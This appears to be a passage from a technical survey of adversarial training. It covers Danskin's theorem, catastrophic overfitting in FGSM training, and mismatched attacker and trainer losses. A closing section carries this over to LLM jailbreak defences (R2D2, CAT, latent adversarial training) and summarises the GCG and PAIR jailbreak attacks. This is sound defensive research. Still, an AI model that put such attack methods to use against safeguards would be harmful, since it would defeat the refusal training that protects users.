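The stronger argument for using PGD is experimental. Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each image, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses were tightly concentrated, with no extreme outliers. This held for both normally and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

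The perturbations were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be on average, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Along the line between two perturbations, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The perturbations therefore seem to be separate local maxima with similar losses.

This is encouraging for the bounds on e, because if no much higher peak exists, every run of PGD has a small shortfall. It is less encouraging for the gradient, because the gradient-error bounds assume a strongly concave loss, which has only one peak, and the experiment contradicts that assumption. The loss can also be similar at distant perturbations while its gradients with respect to the weights are quite different, and the experiment did not measure those gradients.

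Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist. If PGD reached such a peak from 3 in every 100,000 starting points, 100,000 random starts would miss it with a probability of about 5%. The experiment therefore rules out, with reasonable confidence, peaks that attract a larger share of starts than that, but it can't rule out those that attract a smaller share. In high dimensions, even a region that looks large can have a tiny volume. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so a cube half as wide as the ℓ∞ ball fills only about one part in 10⁹²⁵ of the ball's volume. They therefore limit their conjecture to attacks that use gradients, which they expect to find no maxima much higher than those PGD finds.

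Small differences between local maxima of the loss can also matter near a decision boundary. Mądry et al.'s digit network classified 93.2% of test images correctly under one run of 40-step PGD, but 90.4% when the attacker kept the best of 20 runs. On CIFAR-10, replacing 20-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry's method by less than two percentage points. PGD seems to fall only a little short of the maximum on networks trained against it.

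### Catastrophic overfitting

Training against a single FGSM step takes much less computation, but the gap between the loss it finds and the maximum can grow without warning. *Fast is better than free* introduced the term catastrophic overfitting for this failure, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. Mądry and colleagues had already seen networks in this state, including a wide network trained with FGSM at ε = 8/255 that scored 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

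Cevher compares the best and last epochs of training on CIFAR-10. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training attack | PGD, 40 steps: best | PGD, 40 steps: last | APGD: best | APGD: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.66 | 1.62 | 41.56 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |

At its best, FGSM training yields an accuracy against stronger attacks only about three percentage points below that of PGD training. By the last epoch this accuracy has fallen almost to zero, although the network still classifies 94.22% of FGSM images correctly. It classifies only 75.43% of clean images correctly, so the FGSM attack has begun to make images easier to classify.

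A loss with one weight and one direction of attack shows how this can happen. Let θ and δ both lie between 0 and 1, let δ = 0 be the clean image, and let

g(θ, δ) = (1 − θ)·δ + θ·4δ(1 − δ)

The slope at δ = 0 is 1 + 3θ, which is always positive, so FGSM always moves to δ = 1, where the loss is 1 − θ. This is the true maximiser up to θ = 0.2, so FGSM training lowers the robust loss over that range. For larger θ, the worst perturbation lies strictly between 0 and 1. The robust loss reaches its minimum of 0.75 at θ = 1/3 and then rises, but the loss under FGSM keeps falling, so training continues to θ = 1. There the loss is zero at both the clean image and the FGSM image, but 1 halfway between them, so the shortfall has grown from 0 to 1. The bounds in terms of e still hold, but they are now too loose to be useful.

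PGD with small steps would stop near the true maximum and reverse the trend at θ = 1/3. FGSM can also work if ε is small. Mądry and colleagues note that the loss is then often nearly linear across S, so a single step ends close to where PGD would.

### What happens during the collapse

The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, in real networks, a few "abnormal" adversarial examples appear before the collapse. The attack step lowers the loss on these images instead of raising it, which means the linear approximation has already failed there.

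Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack collapsed at epochs 19 to 21 in three runs. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the training attack no longer pointed towards the perturbations that PGD found.

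Pan also kept a running average of the weights, whose accuracy under PGD stayed at 44% to 46% throughout the event. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, with the FGSM attack recomputed at each point, but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions where the training loss is almost flat, so training does not correct the drift. In the example above, by contrast, the weight moves towards collapse because this lowers the FGSM loss. The FGSM loss does not reveal the damage in either case, but Pan's measurements suggest that real networks can collapse even when doing so lowers the loss little or not at all.

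*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) explains catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to a trigger, the planted pattern that a model learns to respond to in a backdoor attack. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the network can infer the label from the perturbation. This would explain why accuracy is higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, which a weakened attack alone would not explain.

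### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training when the collapse begins. *Fast is better than free* detects it by measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stops when that accuracy drops. It also starts FGSM from a random point, which lets training run longer before the collapse but doesn't prevent it. On CIFAR-10, *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

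Opinions differ on why a random start helps. The original explanation was that it makes the training perturbations more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, reject this and show that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average. The linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances, so FGSM gets closer to the true maximum. At larger ε, even the shorter step is too long, and the collapse returns. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead emphasises recovery from collapse. It removes the random start and switches to PGD for a few batches whenever the network begins to overfit. With this method, robust accuracy recovered from several collapses, while training with random starts alone failed after about 15,000 batches. The two accounts are compatible, since a better approximation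 could prevent some collapses and a few accurate attacks could repair others.

Later methods add more noise, adapt the step size to each image, start from perturbations found in earlier epochs, or penalise signs of distortion. This grouping roughly follows *SORA* (2026), which proposes a one-step attack that uses second-order information. The 2025 thesis takes the last approach, penalising changes in the abnormal examples. In its experiments, this prevented the collapse with little extra computation.

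*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to how the input gradient is spread across the pixels, and replaces the sign step with one suited to another ℓp norm. Combined with random noise and a penalty on changes in the network's output, this step reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using 1.42 times as much computation as FGSM training. With the sign step, the same noise and penalty did not always prevent the collapse, which occurred in one of three runs.

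Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on validation images drops by more than a threshold. Pan adds these resets to a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. That method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without resets, but in none of the four runs with them, which averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the method with resets scored 27.15%, which is 0.25 points above the multi-step reference, with about half the computation.

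The reset works only if the average is still robust. Under plain FGSM training, the average eventually loses its robustness as the weights do, and Pan reports that resetting fails there. The check also needs a strong enough attack. During the collapse, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, while the ten-step attack showed that the network had lost most of its robustness.

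## What if the attacker and the trainer use different losses?

Danskin's theorem lets the training loop hold the perturbation fixed because the attacker maximises the same function that the trainer minimises. Several popular training methods use different functions for the attack and the training, so even an exact attack with a unique maximiser can produce a gradient that points the wrong way.

### The extra term

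Suppose the attacker chooses δ*(θ) to maximise a(θ, δ), while the trainer wants to lower a different loss L(θ, δ) at that perturbation. The trainer's goal is then to minimise F(θ) = L(θ, δ*(θ)). If δ* is differentiable, the chain rule gives

∇F(θ) = ∇θL(θ, δ*) + (dδ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇δL(θ, δ*)

The training loop computes only the first term. The extra term measures how the trainer's loss L changes because the attacker responds to the new weights. It is zero when both use the same loss, since moving δ* within S cannot raise the loss it maximises. When the losses differ, δ* maximises the attacker's loss a, but L may rise or fall as δ moves away from δ*, so the extra term can be nonzero.

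For example, let S be the interval from −1 to 1, with L = (θ − δ)² and a = −(δ − 2θ)². For θ between −1/2 and 1/2, the attacker chooses δ* = 2θ, so F(θ) = θ². At θ = 0.3, the attacker chooses 0.6, and the true derivative of F is 0.6. With δ held at 0.6, the derivative of L with respect to θ is 2 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.6, which has the right size but the wrong sign. The extra term adds the missing 1.2, because δ* changes twice as fast as θ and L rises with δ at a rate of 0.6.

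A training step of size 0.1 therefore moves θ from 0.3 to 0.36 and raises F from 0.09 to 0.13. F keeps rising until θ passes 1/2. After that, the attacker stays at δ = 1, the extra term is zero, and training descends to another minimum at θ = 1. If S had no limits, θ would grow forever.

If the attacker and trainer shared a loss and the attack were exact, small steps could go wrong only at ties or kinks. This example has neither, yet the step goes in the wrong direction at every nonzero θ between −1/2 and 1/2.

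F can also jump. Let S contain only −1 and 1, and let the attacker's loss be a = θδ and the trainer's loss be L = 1 + δ. As θ passes zero from below, the attacker switches from −1 to 1 and F jumps from 0 to 2. Both terms of the derivative are zero on either side of the jump, so even the full formula doesn't reveal it. When the attacker and trainer share a loss, F can't jump under Danskin's conditions, because the maximum of that loss is continuous in θ.

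A mismatch can also be harmless. If L is an increasing function of a at fixed weights, the two losses have the same maximisers and Danskin's theorem applies to L. The extra term also vanishes if small changes in the weights do not change δ*, for example when the attack pushes every pixel firmly against its limit.

### Errors and surrogate losses

The mismatch arises because people who train classifiers care about errors, and cross-entropy is only a proxy for them. The zero-one loss is 1 if the classifier chooses a wrong class and 0 otherwise. It is constant except where the predicted class changes, so its gradient is zero or undefined. Neither the attacker nor the trainer can use that gradient, so both use a surrogate, a loss with useful gradients.

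Cross-entropy is a reasonable surrogate for the trainer. It is at least log 2 whenever the classifier makes an error, so dividing it by log 2 gives an upper bound on the zero-one loss. But the attacker wants to raise the zero-one loss, and raising an upper bound on that loss need not raise the loss itself. Robey, Latorre, Cevher and colleagues make this argument in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023).

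Cevher's lecture gives an example with four classes, of which the first is correct. One perturbation leads to the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0) and another to (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25). The first causes an error and has a cross-entropy of 0.71. The second leaves the answer correct but has a cross-entropy of 1.35, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the second and misses the error.

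The range of cross-entropy values that either a correct or an incorrect prediction can have grows with the number of classes K. A correct prediction needs to give the true class a probability only slightly above 1/K, so its cross-entropy can be anything up to log K, while an incorrect prediction can have a cross-entropy as low as log 2. There is no such range for two classes, but it runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and from 0.69 to 6.9 for ImageNet's 1,000.

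An attack that exactly maximizes the cross-entropy can also fail to find a misclassified input when the classifier is linear. In an example by Robey and colleagues, an input (x₁, x₂) gets the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ for three classes. The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. The cross-entropy reaches its maximum of 0.97 at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier is still correct. Moving the same distance diagonally, to about (0.57, −0.43), gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, which is an error, but the cross-entropy there is only 0.92.

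Using a surrogate in this way still leaves a guarantee on the trained classifier's robustness, contrary to their conclusion that it voids all such guarantees. Every error has a loss of at least log 2, so an attacker can cause errors on at most a fraction ρ/log 2 of examples, and lowering ρ lowers this bound. The bound can be loose, and the attack used to compute it can miss errors, which matters most when people use the attack to measure robustness.

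It is harder to tell whether minimising a surrogate also minimises the worst-case error. The pointwise version of this property is called calibration. Robey and colleagues cite two papers that claim no convex surrogate is calibrated for linear classifiers, and a third that disputes the claim.

### Separate goals for attacker and trainer

Robey and colleagues' remedy gives the attacker a different loss. For each wrong class j, define the margin

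mⱼ(θ, δ) = (score of class j) − (score of the correct class)

A positive margin for any wrong class means an error, so the attacker looks for the perturbation in S and the wrong class that give the largest margin. If even that margin is negative, no perturbation in S causes an error. Unlike the zero-one loss, the margin has gradients that an attack can follow.

The trainer then minimises the cross-entropy at that perturbation. This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem contains the solution of another. It is also a non-zero-sum game, because the attacker's gain no longer equals the trainer's loss. The resulting attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), and its training loop work as follows.

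1. For each wrong class, pick a random starting perturbation in S.
2. Take several gradient steps to raise that class's margin, projecting back into S after each.
3. Keep the perturbation with the largest margin among all the wrong classes.
4. Hold it fixed, compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights, and take a training step.

In the three-class example, BETA finds the diagonal move and the error, but the computation it needs grows with the number of classes. On CIFAR-10 it runs nine attacks on every image. With ten steps per attack, each training step takes about 91 forward and backward passes, compared with 11 for PGD training.

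BETA works well for testing finished networks. On nine leading RobustBench models, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's and took about a fifth of the time on average. A targeted version of APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, did at least as well on all nine with the same number of steps.

### BETA on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and compared BETA with PGD training, TRADES and MART. The table gives accuracies in per cent, first at the best checkpoint and then at the end of training.

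| Training method | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | BETA, 10 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 → 83.2 | 45.9 → 39.5 | 43.6 → 40.2 | 44.4 → 42.6 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6 → 81.4 | 47.8 → 42.9 | 44.3 → 41.0 | 43.3 → 41.3 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8 → 77.2 | 48.4 → 41.6 | 44.8 → 41.2 | 45.0 → 42.9 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0 → 86.7 | 43.9 → 42.6 | 42.6 → 42.6 | 41.4 → 41.0 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 → 85.3 | 45.2 → 45.0 | 44.5 → 44.4 | 44.3 → 44.1 |
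| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 → 81.7 | 49.2 → 48.7 | 46.9 → 45.9 | 45.3 → 45.3 |

At the best checkpoints, the ten-step methods are similarly robust, but BETA is more accurate on clean images. With 20 steps, BETA is also the most robust, but it beats MART by only 0.3 points under APGD and uses about 16 times as many passes per training step.

The ten-step BETA attack found more errors than 40-step PGD on the best checkpoint of every network in the table. The gap was 2.3 points on the PGD-trained network and about 3.5 points on those trained with TRADES and MART. The argument about surrogates predicts this, but BETA also has more chances to succeed because it tries nine target classes.

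The largest differences appear at the end of training. The PGD-trained network's accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack fell 6.5 points after its best checkpoint, while the accuracy of the network trained with ten-step BETA fell 0.2 points. Robey and colleagues therefore claim that BETA eliminates robust overfitting, which they attribute to training against an improper surrogate.

The runs support the first claim for this network and length of training. The explanation is less certain, because BETA changes the number of attacks as well as their goal. A fair test would give PGD the same number of attempts on cross-entropy. The choice of surrogate also can't be the only factor, because in the 2026 comparison of optimisers by Yan and colleagues, replacing SGD with SAM removed the fall in robust accuracy on a Wide ResNet. APGD should be a stronger attack than PGD, but it found fewer errors than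 40-step PGD on the final PGD-trained network. Under APGD that network lost only 1.7 points, so the measured size of the problem depends on the attack used.

### Does BETA need the extra term?

BETA's attacker and trainer use different losses, but its training step holds the perturbation fixed and omits the extra term. To see the effect in the three-class example, we change the third class's score to wx₁, with w slightly above 1, so that the attacker targets this class. As w grows, the best perturbation turns towards x₁, which lowers the cross-entropy a little. The true derivative of the trainer's loss with respect to w is about 0.17, but BETA's gradient gives 0.26, which has the right sign but is about 50% too large.

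For an ℓ∞ ball and a ReLU network, omitting the extra term may often make no difference, because the best perturbation for a margin usually lies at a corner of S, where the term is normally zero. The term can matter if the perturbation lies on a kink instead.

One can also read BETA as ordinary adversarial training with an imperfect attack on cross-entropy. In terms of the margins, the cross-entropy is log(1 + Σ exp(mⱼ)), with the sum over the wrong classes. If m* is the largest margin the attacker can reach, then

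log(1 + exp(m*)) ≤ L(θ, δ*) ≤ φ(θ) ≤ log(1 + (K − 1)·exp(m*))

The shortfall φ(θ) − L(θ, δ*) is therefore less than log(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes. It is much smaller on examples that the network classifies robustly, at most about 0.05 if m* is −5. The earlier guarantees for approximate maximisers then apply to BETA's gradient without any extra term. They are useful when most margins are strongly negative, but they are weak on CIFAR-10, where an attacker can still fool these networks on more than half of the test images.

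### TRADES and MART

TRADES, a method from 2019, trains for accuracy on clean inputs and for stable predictions around them. Write p(x) for the network's class probabilities at x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) measures how far a distribution q is from p, and it is zero only if they are equal. TRADES minimises

−log p_y(x) + β · max { KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) : δ ∈ S }

where β > 0 sets the weight of stability. The attacker maximises only the divergence, but the first term doesn't contain δ and can move inside the maximum. The attacker and trainer therefore share one function of θ and δ, and Danskin's theorem applies to it. The same reasoning covers the average of clean and perturbed loss that Goodfellow and colleagues used, and any penalty on the weights alone.

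The weights affect the divergence through both p(x) and p(x + δ), so the program has to differentiate through both. Some programs treat the clean output as a constant, which changes the gradient. Suppose a network's output is θ(1 + δ), with δ between −1 and 1, and the squared difference between the clean and perturbed outputs replaces the divergence. The squared difference is θ²δ². Its maximum over δ is θ², so the correct gradient is 2θ. If the program holds the clean output constant, it returns 4θ when the attack chose δ = 1 and 0 when it chose δ = −1.

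MART, from 2020, puts more weight on examples that the network finds hard. Its attacker maximises the ordinary cross-entropy −log p_y(x + δ), but its trainer minimises

−log p_y(x + δ) − log(1 − max { pₖ(x + δ) : k ≠ y }) + λ(1 − p_y(x)) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

The terms MART adds to the trainer's loss depend on δ, so the attacker's best perturbation need not maximise that whole loss. The full derivative of the trainer's loss then has an extra term for how the perturbation changes with the weights, which MART leaves out. Letting the attacker maximise the trainer's whole loss would make the two losses the same.

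| Method | Attacker maximises | Trainer minimises | Can δ be held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Cross-entropy at x + δ | The same | Yes |
| TRADES | Divergence from the clean output | Clean cross-entropy plus the divergence | Yes, if the program differentiates through both outputs |
| MART | Cross-entropy at x + δ | Cross-entropy plus other terms in δ | Not in general |
| BETA | Largest margin of a wrong class | Cross-entropy at x + δ | Not in general, with three or more classes |

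The last column assumes an exact attack and Danskin's other conditions, and it does not predict which method works best. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, MART had the highest robust accuracy of the ten-step methods at the best checkpoint under all three attacks shown, so leaving out its extra term cannot have done much harm there.

### Estimating the extra term

One way to compute the extra term is implicit differentiation. At a maximiser inside S, the gradient ∇δa is zero, and it must stay zero as the weights change and the maximiser follows. Differentiating this condition with respect to θ gives

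dδ*/dθ = −(∇²δδ a)⁻¹ ∇²δθ a

In the first example, the second derivatives of a are −2 and 4, so δ* moves at a rate of 2, as before. For a CIFAR-10 image, the first matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, and inverting it for every image would take far too long.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, avoid the inversion by using an attack with simple curvature. Their method, FAST-BAT, starts from a perturbation z, replaces the loss with its linear approximation there, and subtracts a penalty (λ/2)‖δ − z‖². When the attacker targets the trainer's own loss L, the maximiser is a single gradient step without the sign function:

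δ̂ = Π( z + (1/λ)·∇δL(θ, z) )

Changing the weights changes each pixel's derivative, which moves the pixel only if it is strictly inside its limits. The extra term therefore involves only those pixels. If the attack used the sign function, as FGSM does, the term would be zero. FAST-BAT takes the usual gradient with δ̂ held fixed and adds this term with a separate step size.

The added term has a simple interpretation. It is proportional to the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the squared length of ∇δL, counting only pixels inside their limits. With the recommended settings, each update is the same as a step on

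L(θ, δ̂) + 0.05·‖∇δL(θ, δ̂)‖²

with δ̂ and the choice of pixels held fixed. Zhang and colleagues stress that FAST-BAT needs no explicit robustness penalty, but its extra term acts as a penalty on steep input gradients. This could help to prevent catastrophic overfitting, since a one-step attack is more accurate when the loss is flatter.

The FAST-BAT paper also argues that the extra term generally remains for a shared loss if S has a boundary. But the chain-rule argument shows that the term vanishes at an exact, differentiable maximiser, and the optimality conditions in the paper's proof imply the same. The term remains in FAST-BAT because one clipped step rarely ends at a maximiser of L.

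They compared FAST-BAT with FGSM from a random start, the same FGSM method plus a penalty that keeps input gradients aligned, and seven-step PGD. The table gives the accuracy (%) of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs, and the time needed to reach the best checkpoint.

| Training method | Clean, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 | Minutes |
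|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 82.4 | 41.9 | 44.2 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| FGSM, gradient alignment | 79.7 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| FAST-BAT | 80.0 | 45.2 | 68.2 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 81.4 | 47.1 | 61.6 | 23.0 | 121.5 |

FAST-BAT was the most robust of the fast methods. It took about a sixth as long as PGD training but was less robust, by 1.9 points at the smaller ε and 4.2 points at the larger one. On ImageNet, with ε = 2/255, its accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack was 44.6%, compared with 43.4% for training with FGSM from a random start. A version of FAST-BAT that included the curvature of the loss took about a third longer on CIFAR-10 and improved accuracy under PGD by at most 0.3 points.

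These gains may come more from the starting point z than from the extra term. FAST-BAT normally computes z with a preliminary gradient step. When Zhang and colleagues used uniform random noise instead, at ε = 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 27.7% to 21.3%, about the same as the 21.8% for FGSM from a random start. The network also suffered catastrophic overfitting, so the extra term cannot prevent this on its own. Running the full attack without the extra term would measure the term's contribution directly, but they did not test this.

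The preliminary step also makes z depend on the weights, while the formula for the extra term treats z as fixed. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence at a rate of order 1/√T, possibly only to a neighbourhood of a stationary point, but their proof assumes the trainer's loss is smooth in θ. Clipping breaks this assumption because it creates kinks wherever a pixel reaches its limit.

Robey and colleagues call the formulation "pseudo-bilevel" because the attacker's objective depends on both the weights and z, which they describe as a random starting point. They add that it applies only to fast adversarial training, while their own covers adversarial training in general. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) keeps the bilevel view but tries to stop the inner problem from collapsing. Its method, FGSM-PCO, mixes adversarial examples in proportions that depend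 on how well they work against the current network. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that the method can also help an overfitted network recover, and describe overfitting in existing fast methods as unresolved.

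## Does the reasoning carry over to language models?

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but an altered prompt, known as a jailbreak, can still draw a harmful reply. Adversarial training means searching for such prompts and training the model to refuse them too.

For images, S contains only small changes, because a large one could change the correct label. S doesn't need this limit for harmful requests, because a harmful reply is unacceptable whichever prompt triggers it, as Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. S can contain, for example, every sequence of m tokens that an attacker could append to a request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and m = 20, that is about 10⁹⁰ sequences.

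### Danskin's theorem on a finite set

A finite set is compact, and every function on it is continuous in δ, so Danskin's theorem only requires that the loss on each prompt have a continuous gradient with respect to the weights. Many recent language models meet this condition because they use smooth activations such as SiLU.

The proof also becomes simpler. If one prompt has a strictly higher loss than all the others, it keeps the highest loss after any small enough change in the weights. Near θ, φ therefore equals the loss on that prompt and has the same gradient. Because the maximiser doesn't change, the extra derivative term is zero even when the attacker and trainer use different losses. But with different losses, the trainer's loss can still jump when the attacker switches to another prompt.

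The hard part is finding the maximiser among 10⁹⁰ candidates. The three main training methods either search a tiny part of this set or replace it with a continuous set.

### What the attacker raises and the trainer lowers

All three methods train on harmful requests, each paired with a harmful target reply and a refusal. H is the probability that the model gives the target reply to the perturbed prompt, and R is the probability that it refuses.

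| Method | What δ changes | Attacker maximises | Trainer minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Tokens | log H | −log(1 − H) − log R |
| CAT | Token embeddings | log H | log H − log R |
| Targeted LAT | Hidden activations | log H + log(1 − R) | −log(1 − H) − log R |
| Untargeted LAT | Hidden activations | −log R | −log R |

The trainer also minimises a loss on ordinary conversations, which stops the model from refusing everything. This loss doesn't contain δ, so it doesn't affect the argument.

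If the model could give only the target reply or the refusal, R would equal 1 − H and every expression in the last two columns would increase with H. The attacker and trainer would then have the same maximisers, and Danskin's theorem would justify holding δ fixed. Real models can give other replies, which creates a mismatch in every row except the last.

Suppose S contains two prompts. On prompt A, H = 0.3 and R = 0.7. On prompt B, H = 0.2 and R = 0.1, and the model usually replies with something else. R2D2's attacker chooses A, where the trainer's loss is 0.71, although the loss on B is 2.53. If training lowers H on A to just below 0.2, the attacker switches to B and the trainer's loss jumps.

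Part of the worst-case guarantee still holds. The term −log(1 − H) increases with H, so R2D2's attacker does maximise it. Since R is at most 1 − H, −log R is never smaller than −log(1 − H) on the same prompt. Lowering −log R on the attacker's prompt therefore lowers an upper bound on the worst-case value of −log(1 − H). But on some other prompt, the model may still give neither the harmful reply nor the refusal.

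### Searching over prompts

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, introduced R2D2, which uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) as its attacker. GCG combines gradients with a greedy search over tokens to raise H. A full search takes about 20 minutes per prompt on a model with 7 billion weights, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 prompts and improves them during training. At each training step, it draws eight prompts from the pool, applies five GCG steps to each and then updates the weights. Every 50 training steps, it resets a fifth of the pool.

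R2D2, like the faster algorithm of Shafahi and colleagues, never completes the inner maximisation at fixed weights. Five GCG steps take 2,565 forward passes, which can test only a minute fraction of S. The bounds for inexact maximisers still apply in principle, but nobody knows how far the attack's loss is below the maximum.

Training Mistral 7B with R2D2 for 500 steps took 16 hours on eight GPUs. GCG then elicited 5.9% of harmful behaviours from the trained model, compared with 31.8% from Llama 2 7B Chat. These are different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of R2D2 alone. A fairer comparison is with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base, and the R2D2 model was more robust than Zephyr under every attack tested. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

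### Perturbing embeddings

A language model converts each token into a vector, its embedding, before processing it. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) perturb these vectors instead of searching over tokens. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), can move each embedding in the prompt by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. They set ε to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average embedding length, depending on the model, and take ten gradient steps to raise H.

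The perturbation set is now a product of closed balls, so it is compact. It also stays fixed during training, because the method adjusts only the linear layers and not the embeddings. The attack maximizes the same log H term that training minimizes, so an exact attack gives the gradient of a worst-case loss for that term. The attack does not maximize −log R, and because δ can now move continuously with the weights, the extra derivative term need not vanish. Xhonneux and colleagues mention computing a separate attack for each term as possible future work. Each term would then be a robust loss, but training would require a second attack.

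Their other method, CAPO, has a less obvious mismatch. It measures how much more the trained model favours the refusal over the harmful reply than the original model did, and penalises the squared difference between this increase and a target value. If the increase is already above the target, an attack that reduces it can lower the training loss by bringing it closer to the target.

Low worst-case loss over the balls doesn't guarantee robustness to changes in the text. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are about 1.4 average lengths apart, so a ball with a radius of 0.1 around one doesn't reach the other. An appended suffix adds new embeddings, which these balls don't cover. Whether robustness transfers from embeddings to text therefore has to be tested empirically.

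The first results were encouraging. The PAIR attack succeeded on 10% of 40 harmful requests against a Zephyr model trained with CAT, compared with 40% against the R2D2 model. R2D2 training needed about 299 times as many forward and backward passes as continuous training. Across Gemma models trained with different settings, the loss under embedding attacks correlated at 0.99 with the loss under GCG. Fine-tuning with CAPO's loss but without an attack gave no robustness, so the perturbations mattered.

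The same experiments revealed a weakness of R2D2 that standard benchmarks had missed. The model had partly learned to refuse a sentence pattern. It often refused harmless requests written in the same grammatical style as its harmful training examples, and answered harmful ones written in another style.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for the transfer. It studies a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. For this model, it proves an upper bound on the error under attacks on the original inputs, which decreases as the embedding radius used in training grows. The attacker and trainer use the same squared loss in this model, so the proof doesn't cover the mismatch between their losses in CAT. The bound also depends on the singular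 values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. Adding a penalty on the variance of these singular values to CAT improved the trade-off between robustness and usefulness in tests on six language models.

### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack further inside the network. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the earlier layers' activations f_θ(x), so the later layers g_θ output g_θ(f_θ(x) + δ) instead of g_θ(f_θ(x)). The length of δ is at most ε, so the set S of allowed perturbations doesn't depend on the weights, even though the activations do. The trainer holds δ fixed and differentiates through both groups of layers.

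A perturbation of fixed size can still have less effect as the weights change. Suppose the earlier layers multiply a number x by c and the later layers divide by c. Without an attack, the output is x for every c, but a perturbation δ added between them changes the output by δ/c. Training can therefore lower the robust loss by increasing c, without changing the model's response to any text.

In the original, untargeted form of LAT, the attacker maximises the trainer's loss on the desired reply, so Danskin's theorem applies directly if the network is smooth and the attack is exact. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a targeted attack that raises the probability of a specific harmful reply and lowers that of the refusal. In the example with two prompts, this attacker would correctly choose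 B, but it would wrongly choose A over a prompt with H = R = 0.01, where the trainer's loss is 4.6. Untargeted LAT fits the theorem better, yet it did about as well as targeted LAT under some attacks and much worse under others.

Their main experiment perturbed the embeddings and four hidden layers of Llama 3 8B, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, compared with 3.9% after refusal training without perturbations. PAIR's success rate fell from 8.9% to 3.3%, compared with 14.3% after refusal training without perturbations. Training with perturbations lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. Because the experiment perturbed the embeddings and hidden layers together, these results don't isolate the hidden layers' contribution. On Llama 2, the method outperformed R2D2 on most measures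 with over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes.

### Later tests

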